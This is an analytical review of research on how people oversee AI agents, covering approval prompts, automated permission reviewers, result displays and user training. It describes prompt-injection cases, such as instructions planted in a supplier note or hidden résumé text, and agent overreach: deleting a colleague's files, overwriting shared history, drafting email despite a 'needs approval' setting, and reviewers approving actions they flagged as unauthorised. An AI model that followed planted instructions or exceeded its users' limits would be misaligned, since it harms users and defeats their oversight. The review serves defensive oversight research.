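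A win rate is also the wrong measure for deciding whether to check an agent's work. It measures how often people preferred one model's answer to another's, and a model could win 70% of comparisons about travel while getting the date wrong in many of them. Ties are ambiguous too, because two answers can be equally good or equally bad. The comparisons cover replies to single prompts, not long tasks with payments and deletions. An estimate of how often the agent gets each kind of booking wrong would be more useful to a traveller, because it would show which bookings to check.

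### Cheaper checks or more convincing work?

Research on AI advice has tested many more displays than research on agents. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found mixed results. Designs that made people think before accepting advice (cognitive forcing) tended to help them accept good advice and reject bad advice, and so did second opinions. Explanations that listed the factors behind the advice or gave similar examples generally had no effect. Showing the AI's uncertainty also had no effect, which suggests that reliability estimates may not help either, although the review cites only one study of uncertainty displays.

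These findings may not carry over well to agents. In 20 of the 22 studies, some or all of the participants made their own decision before they saw the AI's advice, so they had something to compare it with. People usually delegate a task to an agent to avoid working out the answer themselves. Most of the studies also recruited people without relevant expertise and asked them only to accept or reject advice.

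The effort of checking explains many of the mixed results. Sabouri and colleagues cite work by Vasconcelos and others in which explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer easier to verify. When checking took more effort than it seemed worth, people accepted the answer. They also cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but people preferred less demanding designs, even though they did worse with them. A developer who chose the most popular display could therefore end up with a less effective one.

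The experiments with agents fit this explanation fairly well. A formula beside the cells it fills, or an itinerary beside the request, gives users something specific to compare. A flowchart of sensible steps, or a tick that repeats the agent's own claim, mostly just reassures them. Dissanayake and colleagues likewise found that programmers were often highly confident when they missed silent errors, sometimes after generic checks that didn't reveal the problem.

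Making checks faster is of limited use if users find no more errors. In the final Microsoft comparison, participants averaged 3.9 minutes per answer with the original trace and 3.7 minutes with the new display, and identified 54% of the wrong answers with either. If time is worth $1 a minute and one answer in 20 is wrong, reviewing an answer is worthwhile when an error would cost more than about $143 with the trace or $136 with the display. If a display helped people find 90% of the errors in the same 3.7 minutes, the threshold with the display would fall to about $82.

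Finding an error also doesn't help if the user can't act on it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods for agents that use a computer. The method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than their ability to correct those actions.

None of these experiments with agents included planted instructions, so they don't show whether any of the displays would help users notice an attack. The same reasoning suggests trying a display for email agents in which the mail server lists every address the agent has written to, including those in messages it has since deleted. A user could scan that list in seconds. A list of recipients wouldn't help the hiring manager, because the agent hadn't sent anything. The manager would need to see the résumé text that the agent had read but that was invisible on the page.

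## Do approval requests protect users better than automated review?

An approval request informs the user, as a display does, and also makes the agent wait, so a user who spots a problem can stop the action before it does harm. But the protection depends on users reading the requests, understanding them and refusing the harmful ones. Several studies from 2026 measured how often users do this.

### Three ways to control what an agent does

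The user can approve each action, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* calls Manual mode. The user can also set rules in advance, so that one decision covers a class of actions. For example, the agent may read anything in one folder, must ask before spending money, and may never delete email. With automated review, a second AI system decides instead of the user.

Most products combine these methods. Wang and colleagues examined 21 systems in April 2026 and found approval requests in 15, limits on where the agent can work in 16, and written rules in 14. They argue that each method trades the user's effort against safety. Approval is strict in principle but takes a lot of effort. Limits on folders or websites take less effort but tend to loosen, because every click on "always allow" widens them and only two systems let users narrow them again. Few ordinary users can write rules precise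 enough for software to enforce.

Claude Code's automated review doesn't cover reading files or editing those inside the project, since users can normally undo such edits. Other actions, such as shell commands, go to a fast filter that leans towards blocking, and whatever it flags then goes through a slower check. In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the slower check cut this to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overreach that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

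### How often people refuse a dangerous command

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because users who judged every request correctly would also approve 97% if that share of requests were harmless.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That may be true, but people can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different approach. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people could not tell faulty plans from sound ones.

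To test whether people refuse dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then gave the same dangerous commands to its automated reviewer.

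The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). The published counts also show how far their decisions overlapped.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person check whatever the automated reviewer allowed would have helped very little in this experiment. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, so adding their checks would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Users would also have had to answer all the prompts that automated review is meant to remove.

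Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation, but testers who approved everything quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would explain part of the drop.

The results favour the automated reviewer by a wide margin, but the experiment has limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when people leave it running for longer. The testers had no code, data or money of their own at risk, and knew that approving a command in a test environment was unlikely to hurt anyone. Developers working on their own projects might refuse more commands, but they would have to refuse more than six times as many to match the reviewer.

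The choice of commands also matters, because an automated reviewer should find clearly dangerous ones easiest to catch. Overreach in real work is harder to recognise because it is usually related to what the user asked for. For its March tests, Anthropic collected 52 such actions from its employees' sessions, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

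In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, if a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) and the agent overwrote the project's shared history, the reviewer would treat the request as permission for the overwrite. Anthropic said that switching to automated review was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, though few of its testers seem to have been that careful.

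### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

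Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real work and real losses. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic recommends personal review for important changes to live systems, so its more careful customers would use manual approval where serious damage is possible.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If Anthropic's safety systems flagged sessions with automated review about 2.6 times as often as the others, the overall rates of serious harm would be equal. The published figures don't include how often each kind was flagged.

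Under manual approval, users also don't approve every action. By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered an entire programming language, which can be used to do almost anything the user can. These broad rules are set aside under automated review but still apply under manual approval, so users may never have been asked about some of the harmful actions in manual sessions. The comparison therefore shows how the two modes perform as people use them, and is weaker evidence of how well a person and an AI system judge the same request.

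*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found the same two weaknesses among 290 public reports of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could do so. Problems with user approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. A few reports involved both. The reports show how approval fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people rarely publish accounts of refusing a bad command.

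### When people set the rules themselves

Setting rules in advance should avoid both problems, since people decide calmly, once, before the prompts start. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and tidying up in the evening. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 11 were needed for the user's request, such as booking the airport ride, and 7 were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass.

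Some participants approved or refused every action. Others had an automated reviewer that let some actions through and asked them about the rest. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approve each action | Automated review | Rules in advance |
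|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than people with automated review. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan had added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the gaps were slightly larger among people assigned at random.

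The rules did little because most of them only told the agent to ask. Of the 140 rules that participants set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The agent therefore asked for approval for most of the overreach, and participants usually gave it. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133.

Broad categories explain some of this reluctance to commit. A person who forbids all spending can't get the airport ride, and one who allows all spending may also end up paying for a lounge pass. But broad categories don't explain the rules participants set for private information. In the simulated day, "never" would have blocked two overreach actions in that category and nothing useful, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Keeping the choice open was understandable because they couldn't know what requests would come, but it left the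 decision to a moment when the agent had a plausible reason for requesting the data.

The group with rules also approved more of the requests they saw, and Yan's experiment can't fully explain why. Part of the difference arose because people who chose "never" got no request, which left the more permissive participants to respond. But the overall figures include those automatic refusals as blocked overreach, and the group still did worse. Perhaps having set rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. In all three groups, participants said they felt in control.

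Yan's automated reviewer could allow an action or ask the user, but it couldn't block anything. It asked about ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, and users approved 46% of the overreach. If the reviewer had blocked those ten actions, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with three of the 11 actions the user needed. The 53.9% therefore measures how people respond when an AI system passes them a doubtful request. It is a poor guide to systems like Claude Code's, which normally block the action and let the agent look for another way.

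### Is it a mistake to approve something you didn't request?

Yan counts an approved action as overreach if the original task didn't require it. But people can change their minds about what they want when an agent suggests something useful. If a traveller who didn't ask for insurance understands the agent's offer and accepts it, the agent has permission to buy it.

The approval rates for the seven actions suggest that participants did consider what each one involved.

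| Unrequested action | Approve each action | Automated review | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
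| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Nearly everyone accepted the call to the airport, which does no harm and might help. The fewest people accepted the public post, which could reveal to a burglar that the house is empty. These approvals don't seem equally bad. If we exclude the call, people asked to approve each action accepted 32% of the remaining overreach, compared with 40% for those with automated review and 61% for those with rules. The groups stay in the same order, so the main result doesn't depend on including the call.

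A better test is whether people approved things they didn't want. Before the simulated day, participants said how an agent should handle examples of overreach. The group with rules later received approval requests for 56 overreach actions they had said the agent should never take, and approved 24 of them. Some people may have had good reasons once they saw the details, but their earlier answers may also have reflected only nominal awareness. The money and messages were also imaginary, so approving an action had no real consequences.

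The practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied also cared whether they could undo an action. By that standard, approving the lounge pass matters little even if the traveller regrets it, but permanently deleting the timesheet could be a mistake despite its being on a list of files to tidy up.

### Why people did better in one study than in the other

People who were asked to approve every action in Yan's experiment refused 59.6% of the agent's overreach, although much of it was mild. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of commands that were clearly dangerous. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap in refusal rates.

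Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money, the recipient or the data involved, whereas Anthropic's testers saw commands. Even an expert can find commands hard to judge, because their effects often aren't clear from the text. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to approve `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever the file contains.

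Bad requests were also far more common in Yan's study, where someone who approved all 18 actions without reading them would have been wrong seven times. A tester who approved 60 prompts without reading them would have been wrong once, and might have concluded from the 59 harmless ones that reading was unnecessary. Real work is much closer to the 60-prompt test than to Yan's study.

Attention probably mattered as well. Yan's participants only had to make decisions, in a session of about 11 minutes that opened with questions about what agents should be allowed to do. Anthropic's testers were writing code, and each prompt interrupted them. People in HAT-Lab were also busy with a task, and they noticed only a quarter of the attacks even when an alert stopped their work.

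These explanations have different remedies. Clearer prompts should help if people can't tell a harmful command from a harmless one, but fewer prompts would do more good if they can tell and have stopped expecting harmful ones. Signal detection can separate the two explanations, but it requires knowing how often Anthropic's testers refused harmless commands, which Anthropic didn't publish. If they refused 3%, the same share that real users refuse of all prompts, their sensitivity (d′), or ability to tell the two kinds of command apart, was about 0.8. That would be much worse than the score of about 1.8 for people who approved each action in Yan's study. But if the testers refused only one harmless command in 1,000, their sensitivity was about 2.0. They would then have been just as good at recognising danger as the people in Yan's study, but much less ready to refuse.

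### Requests that show the consequences

An approval request usually describes only the next action, which can look harmless even when its result is harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the filename doesn't show that the file contains the full records.

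Hossain and colleagues designed an approval request that repeats the user's original restriction, states exactly what the agent is about to send, and explains in a sentence that the file was built from the raw invoice records. The explanation comes from a separate program that tracks where each file's contents came from, so a hijacked agent can't write it. Users can click through to the events behind the explanation.

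In November 2026, they reported an experiment in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. A quarter of the volunteers saw an ordinary prompt and a quarter saw the new design. The rest saw the full technical details of the action, either alone or with the user's restriction and a complete log of events. The sensitivity figures below are calculated from the published counts.

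| Request shows | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Sensitivity (d′) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23 seconds |
| Details, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33 seconds |

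People became somewhat more likely to refuse any request, but they also became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Most of the improvement came from giving them the facts. The new design, which arranged the facts by consequence, seemed to help more than the log, but with only 20 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either one.

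The new design took about 17 seconds longer than the ordinary prompt and reduced harmful approvals by about 31 percentage points. If the user's time is worth $1 a minute, the delay costs about 28 cents per request. That would be worthwhile if a harmful action cost more than about $1.80 when half of all requests are harmful, as in the experiment, or more than about $900 when one in 1,000 is. Explaining the consequences of every action would therefore mostly waste the user's time, but an explanation before the agent sends company files to an outsider could easily be worth 17 seconds.

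A clear summary can also be wrong. In a separate test of 120 violations, the tracking program missed seven and couldn't reach a verdict on six more. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but mistaken summary could make people trust a request they would otherwise have questioned, though their experiment didn't include any mistaken summaries. They also tried having the program automatically block actions it recognised as violations, without asking a person. For one agent, this cut the harmful actions carried out from 52 in 120 attacked runs to 6, while harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100.

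Users may not need to approve changes to files in advance. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It asks in advance only about access that nobody can undo, such as reading a private security key. Otherwise the agent works without interruption, and at the end the user sees a list of the files it added, changed or deleted. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user, who would have one list to read instead of dozens of prompts. But a user could skim that list too, and the method doesn't work for emails or payments, because they reach someone else before the user can review them.

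### What automated review leaves to the user

Automated review determines whether the agent may perform an action, but the user still has to decide which tasks to hand over and set the limits.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, showed how important those limits are. They gave the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files, and deliberately left some limits out of the requests. In one example, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of projects without specifying whose files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved.

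During these tasks, the three reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the intended limits. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating those limits, for example, that the agent could delete only that user's files. They had the reviewers judge the same actions with and without the added sentence.

| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved, limits unstated | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, limits unstated | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
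|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Without the sentence, Claude Code's reviewer blocked a larger share of permitted actions than of forbidden ones. This reflects a lack of information more than poor judgement, since 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had read. More capable reviewing models didn't reliably do better, which supports Wang and colleagues' argument that no model can supply what only the user knows.

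Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the extra sentence, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 attempts. Adding the sentence was more effective than any reviewer. However, the sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they contained exactly the right limits. A real user has to think of the limits and may forget, for example, that a colleague keeps files in the same place.

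Yan's participants were reluctant to make rules for all future spending or all private data. A limit for one task is easier to set, because the user knows what the task is. A system could also build narrow rules from the approvals that users give anyway, as ConLeash does in *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026). When an agent wants to email a brochure, the user can allow future emails with files from a particular folder to a particular recipient, instead of allowing all email. If the agent later tries to send something else, ConLeash requests approval again. In a study with 16 people, participants chose these narrow lasting permissions 3.5 times as often as they chose the usual "always allow" in an ordinary system. This suggests that people will commit to a rule when it is specific enough, although such a small study can't show that they would choose safe rules.

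Users also control what an agent can access, but products don't always make this easy. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action covered by a permission, but its agent mode, which operated a remote browser, opened Gmail without offering any way to set permissions. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop work, a session kept its access to a folder once granted, and the researchers found no way to revoke it within the app.

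Users still have to decide how far to trust the reviewer, and the measured miss rates vary widely. Anthropic's reviewer missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands and, in tests by Yang and colleagues, 54% of actions that broke unstated limits. An earlier version missed 17% of the overreach in sessions by Anthropic's employees. In tests by Trajectory Labs, the reviewer did much better against planted instructions. A user who knows only one of these figures could easily trust the reviewer with actions it often misses.

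Automated reviewers may also apply a different standard from the user's. When the user had stated limits, Codex's reviewer often identified an action as unauthorised but approved it anyway if it rated the possible damage as modest. In one run, it approved 16 of the 30 unauthorised actions that it rated as medium risk. A user who wrote "delete only my files" would probably object to the deletion of a colleague's files, even small ones.

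Users sometimes don't know that a reviewer is deciding for them. Michael and Roesner set Claude's chatbot to "Needs approval" for email, but it created a draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A draft is harmless, but a user who relies on that setting expects to see each action first and has no reason to look for actions taken without approval.

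Until recently, these questions mainly concerned programmers. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, but noted that its published safety data came only from Claude Code. Many people will use those apps for email and documents, and will know less than a programmer about what the reviewer should have stopped. Yan's participants were users like these, but the reviewer in that study referred every overreaching action back to them, so it is still unknown how they would fare with a reviewer that decides for itself.

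## Does training change behaviour or only awareness?

Even with automated review, users still have to choose an agent, set its limits and judge its work, and companies have begun to promote training in these skills. Threatcop, a security-training vendor, describes a course that covers which agents to use, what to let them access, how to recognise manipulated output and when to reject a proposed action. No published randomised trial appears to have tested whether such training changes what people do with AI agents. The closest evidence comes from lessons about chatbots and from training against phishing, in which attackers use deceptive emails to steal passwords or break into computers.

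### Four things training could change

A course could help someone who uses a travel agent in four ways, and each needs its own measure.

| What could change | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The traveller knows that an email can hijack the agent | A quiz |
| Recognition | The traveller sees that a strange payment came from a planted instruction | How many attacked results people question, and how many clean ones |
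| Checking at the right moment | The traveller opens the organisers' emails before the agent pays | A record of what people open and stop, and when |
| Restricting access | The traveller lets the agent write only to approved addresses | The permissions people grant, and whether those limits are still in place weeks later |

A quiz tests only knowledge, because reading the question reminds people of the danger. Someone answering "Can an email hijack an agent?" only has to recall a fact. When the same person uses an agent to book a flight, they have to think of the danger unprompted, recognise it in a particular email and interrupt a task that seems to be going well. A promise to be careful also shows only that people know they should be careful.

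Several studies measure little more than awareness. In *Think First, Verify Always*, Aydin (2025) gave 76 adults a three-minute lesson on questioning and verifying AI output, and 75 others a lesson on passwords, updates and backups. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the first group scored 65.3% and the second 57.4%. Aydin marked some answers by how well they applied the lesson's own principles, which favoured the people who had just heard them.

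*TrainShield* (2026) describes software that teaches users about a threat when they encounter a real or simulated one. After about two weeks, users rated its effect on their awareness above 4 out of 5, but the survey didn't measure whether they avoided more attacks. Similarly, in a randomised trial, Ayre, Taba and colleagues measured which health questions 592 Australian adults intended to ask ChatGPT, not which ones they asked (*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*).

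### Lessons about how AI works

Two experiments with school students recorded behaviour. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 final-year Estonian students eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of them wrong. Just beforehand, 19 had spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it wisely. The other 17 had read only a general introduction.

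*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop in which French pupils aged 13 to 15 practised judging a chatbot's answers and improving their prompts. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

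The table treats wrong answers and incomplete prompts as bad suggestions. The sensitivity figures are calculated from the group averages.

| | Bad suggestions rejected | Good suggestions rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru, without the full text | 44% | 19% | 0.73 |
| Puppart and Aru, with the full text | 51% | 37% | 0.37 |
| Clerc and colleagues, no workshop | 33% | 21% | 0.38 |
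| Clerc and colleagues, after the workshop | 49% | 26% | 0.62 |

Students who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works, but rejected almost twice as many of its correct answers. They also rejected slightly more wrong answers, though that increase could easily be chance. Counting only wrong answers would have made the lesson look mildly helpful, which is why Raees and Papangelis also treat rejecting correct advice as a failure.

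The workshop did better. Pupils who attended rejected more of the bad prompts than those who did not, with no reliable difference for the good ones. When they accepted a bad prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. The pupils' questionnaire answers about AI and their own thinking habits did not predict any of this behaviour.

Practice may have made the difference, but the two studies also differed in age group, task and length of lesson. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than individual pupils at random, and the rise in sensitivity could be due to chance. Spotting an incomplete prompt is also easier than finding a silent error in finished work.

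In a larger randomised experiment, reported in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had 141 US adults play a language model in training, while 133 others watched a video on the history of AI. Participants then talked to a manipulative chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money for no particular cause or recommended hotels, some of them marked as featured. The role-play reduced the odds of persuasion by 42%, although the plausible range runs from 1% to 66%.

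Trust ratings fell by about the same amount in both groups, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the effect. But the chatbot also persuaded fewer people to give to charity, so some of the resistance may have been general suspicion. Fan and colleagues tested people in the same session, so the result doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

Knowing the subject may matter more than knowing about AI for relying on its advice appropriately. Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, gave 50 undergraduates 14 programming problems with chatbot advice that was misleading on six of them. Students who rated themselves higher on programming knowledge, programming confidence or enjoyment of thinking problems through tended to rely on the advice more appropriately (correlations of 0.33 to 0.37). Self-rated AI literacy had no significant correlation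 with appropriate reliance, but with only 50 students, a correlation weaker than about 0.28 would not have been significant.

These are correlations, so they don't show that teaching students to program would improve their reliance on AI. The benefit also seems to have come mainly from accepting good advice. Students with more programming knowledge rejected less of it, but none of the traits measured beforehand was associated with following less of the misleading advice.

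### Phishing training at work

Phishing trials have followed thousands of people in their ordinary jobs, often for months. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed an eight-month trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health. Each employee received a simulated phishing email about once a month, and clicking its link counted as a failure.

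The organisation had randomly assigned employees to five groups. In four groups, employees who clicked on an email saw a training page. The page was either static or interactive, and its advice was either general or specific to that email. In the fifth group, employees who clicked saw only an error message. The click rates below are simple averages over the trial's ten emails.

| Training after a click | Average click rate | Training sessions completed |
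|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | – |
| Static, general | 12.2% | 32.6% |
| Static, specific | 12.0% | 24.2% |
| Interactive, general | 11.9% | 15.6% |
| Interactive, specific | 12.1% | 23.5% |

Training reduced clicks by an average of 1.7 percentage points, but the content of the email mattered far more. About 2% of people clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with 31% who clicked on one about holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

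Interactive training looks better if we consider only the people who finished it. They had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who received interactive training but hadn't completed any. With static training, each additional page completed went with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. Ho and colleagues think the interactive exercises may have taught people something, because if finishers were simply more careful, those who finished static pages should have done better too. But the interactive exercises took more effort to finish, so the people who finished them may have been more careful than those who finished static pages. Comparing everyone randomly assigned to each type of training avoids this problem, and that comparison shows almost no difference between the two.

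More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Compulsory training showed no clear benefit either, since employees who had completed their annual security course in the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue for it.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, ran a randomised trial with 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm. One group watched lectures and took a quiz, another also did interactive exercises, and a third had no training. Within three months, each person received one simulated phishing email. Neither kind of training significantly changed how many people clicked on it or reported it. But the untrained group had only 462 people, so the trial could easily have missed an improvement as small as the one in San Diego.

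Both trials tested people well after the lesson, which matters because the benefits of training can fade. In earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review, quiz scores rose right afterwards but fell back to their old level within four to five months, and in one study within a month.

### What carries over to agents

People who skip a phishing lesson or forget it when they are busy will probably do the same with a lesson on agents. Convincing attacks will probably also still succeed much more often than crude ones, whatever the training.

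Recognising an attack may be harder with agents than with email. Someone inspecting a stranger's email can see signs such as an odd address or an unlikely request. An agent's user receives work they asked for from a tool they chose, and the planted instruction may be in a file they never open. A person can also defeat most phishing emails by not clicking, but that habit doesn't help when an agent recommends the wrong job applicant.

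Restricting an agent's access may be easier. A user can block an agent from writing to strangers, whereas few employees can stop reading email from them. That one decision, made calmly, can protect hundreds of later tasks, even after the user has forgotten the training. The phishing trials did not test this kind of restriction.

A course on access would have to be specific, because most people in Yan's experiment avoided firm rules for broad categories. It might do better to teach people to state the limits of each task, since stating limits worked well in the tests by Yang, Zhou and colleagues. We don't know whether training would help users think of the right limits.

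### Simulated attacks and the risk of general suspicion

Simulated attacks, like those in the "security flight simulator" that Li and colleagues propose, may be useful because they provide practice and feedback that ordinary use rarely offers. Users need that feedback because they often don't realise they have missed something. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, programmers were often highly confident when they missed silent errors.

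HAT-Lab provides weak support for such training, because participants who noticed an attack only said they would be more cautious. Participants who said they had relied on their own judgement noticed 19.6% of attacks, compared with 14.1% for all participants. But HAT-Lab included no tasks without attacks, so it could not show whether these participants also doubted sound work more often.

The main objection is that simulated attacks could make people suspicious of everything, like the user in the first section who caught more errors only by questioning far more results. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested deliberate suspicion in 131 people who classified images with advice they believed came from an AI. Those randomly assigned to be told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice did worse than those given neutral instructions. A simulator in which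 almost every task contains an attack could have a similar effect, so simulators should include many clean tasks and show trainees when their doubts were groundless.

False alarms can cost more than the training. Suppose an hour in the simulator costs $60 of a user's time, and the user gives an agent 2,500 tasks a year. At the earlier illustrative rate of one successful attack in 5,000 tasks, the user would face an average of one attack every two years. If training raised the share of attacks the user stopped from 10% to 30%, it would prevent an average of 0.1 attacks a year. It would then pay for itself within a year if an attack cost more than $600. But if the user also questioned one more sound result in every 100, at $3 each, the false alarms would cost another $75 a year, and an attack would have to cost more than $1,350 for the training to pay for itself in that time.

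### A trial that would decide it

A decisive trial would randomly assign people who already use agents to an hour in the simulator, an hour-long lecture on the same attacks, or a one-line reminder that agents can be manipulated. The trial needs the reminder group because, in one phishing study that Ho and colleagues cite, employees who received only warning emails did as well as those who received training.

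Eight weeks later, participants would use an agent for several days of realistic work, in accounts where an attack could do no damage. Most tasks would contain no mistakes or attacks, a few would contain ordinary mistakes, and a few would contain attacks unlike those in the training. For example, if the simulator had used a note hidden in a résumé, the test could use a calendar invitation that makes the agent forward private mail. The attacks should also vary in difficulty, since Rozema and Davis found that 7.0% of people clicked on the phishing emails rated easiest to spot and 15.0% on the hardest.

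Participants would choose what the agent could access. The researchers would then record which attacks participants stopped before any harm, which clean results they questioned, which tasks they abandoned or redid by hand, and how long everything took. Abandoned tasks matter because someone who gives up on the agent can't fall for an attack but loses the benefit of using it. The analysis should include people who skipped the training, because comparing only those who finished would repeat the problem with the interactive phishing exercises.

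Such a trial is feasible if the benefit is large. If untrained people stop 10% of attacks and training raises that to 20%, a trial with about 200 people per group, each facing one attack, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a gain of 1.7 percentage points, as in San Diego, would take more than 5,000 people per group.

If trained people stopped more attacks without questioning more clean work, the simulator would have improved their judgement. If they did both more often and their sensitivity stayed the same, it would only have made them more suspicious, and the one-line reminder might do that at lower cost. If they stopped no more attacks but gave the agent narrower access, employers could drop the lessons on spotting attacks and teach people to set permissions.
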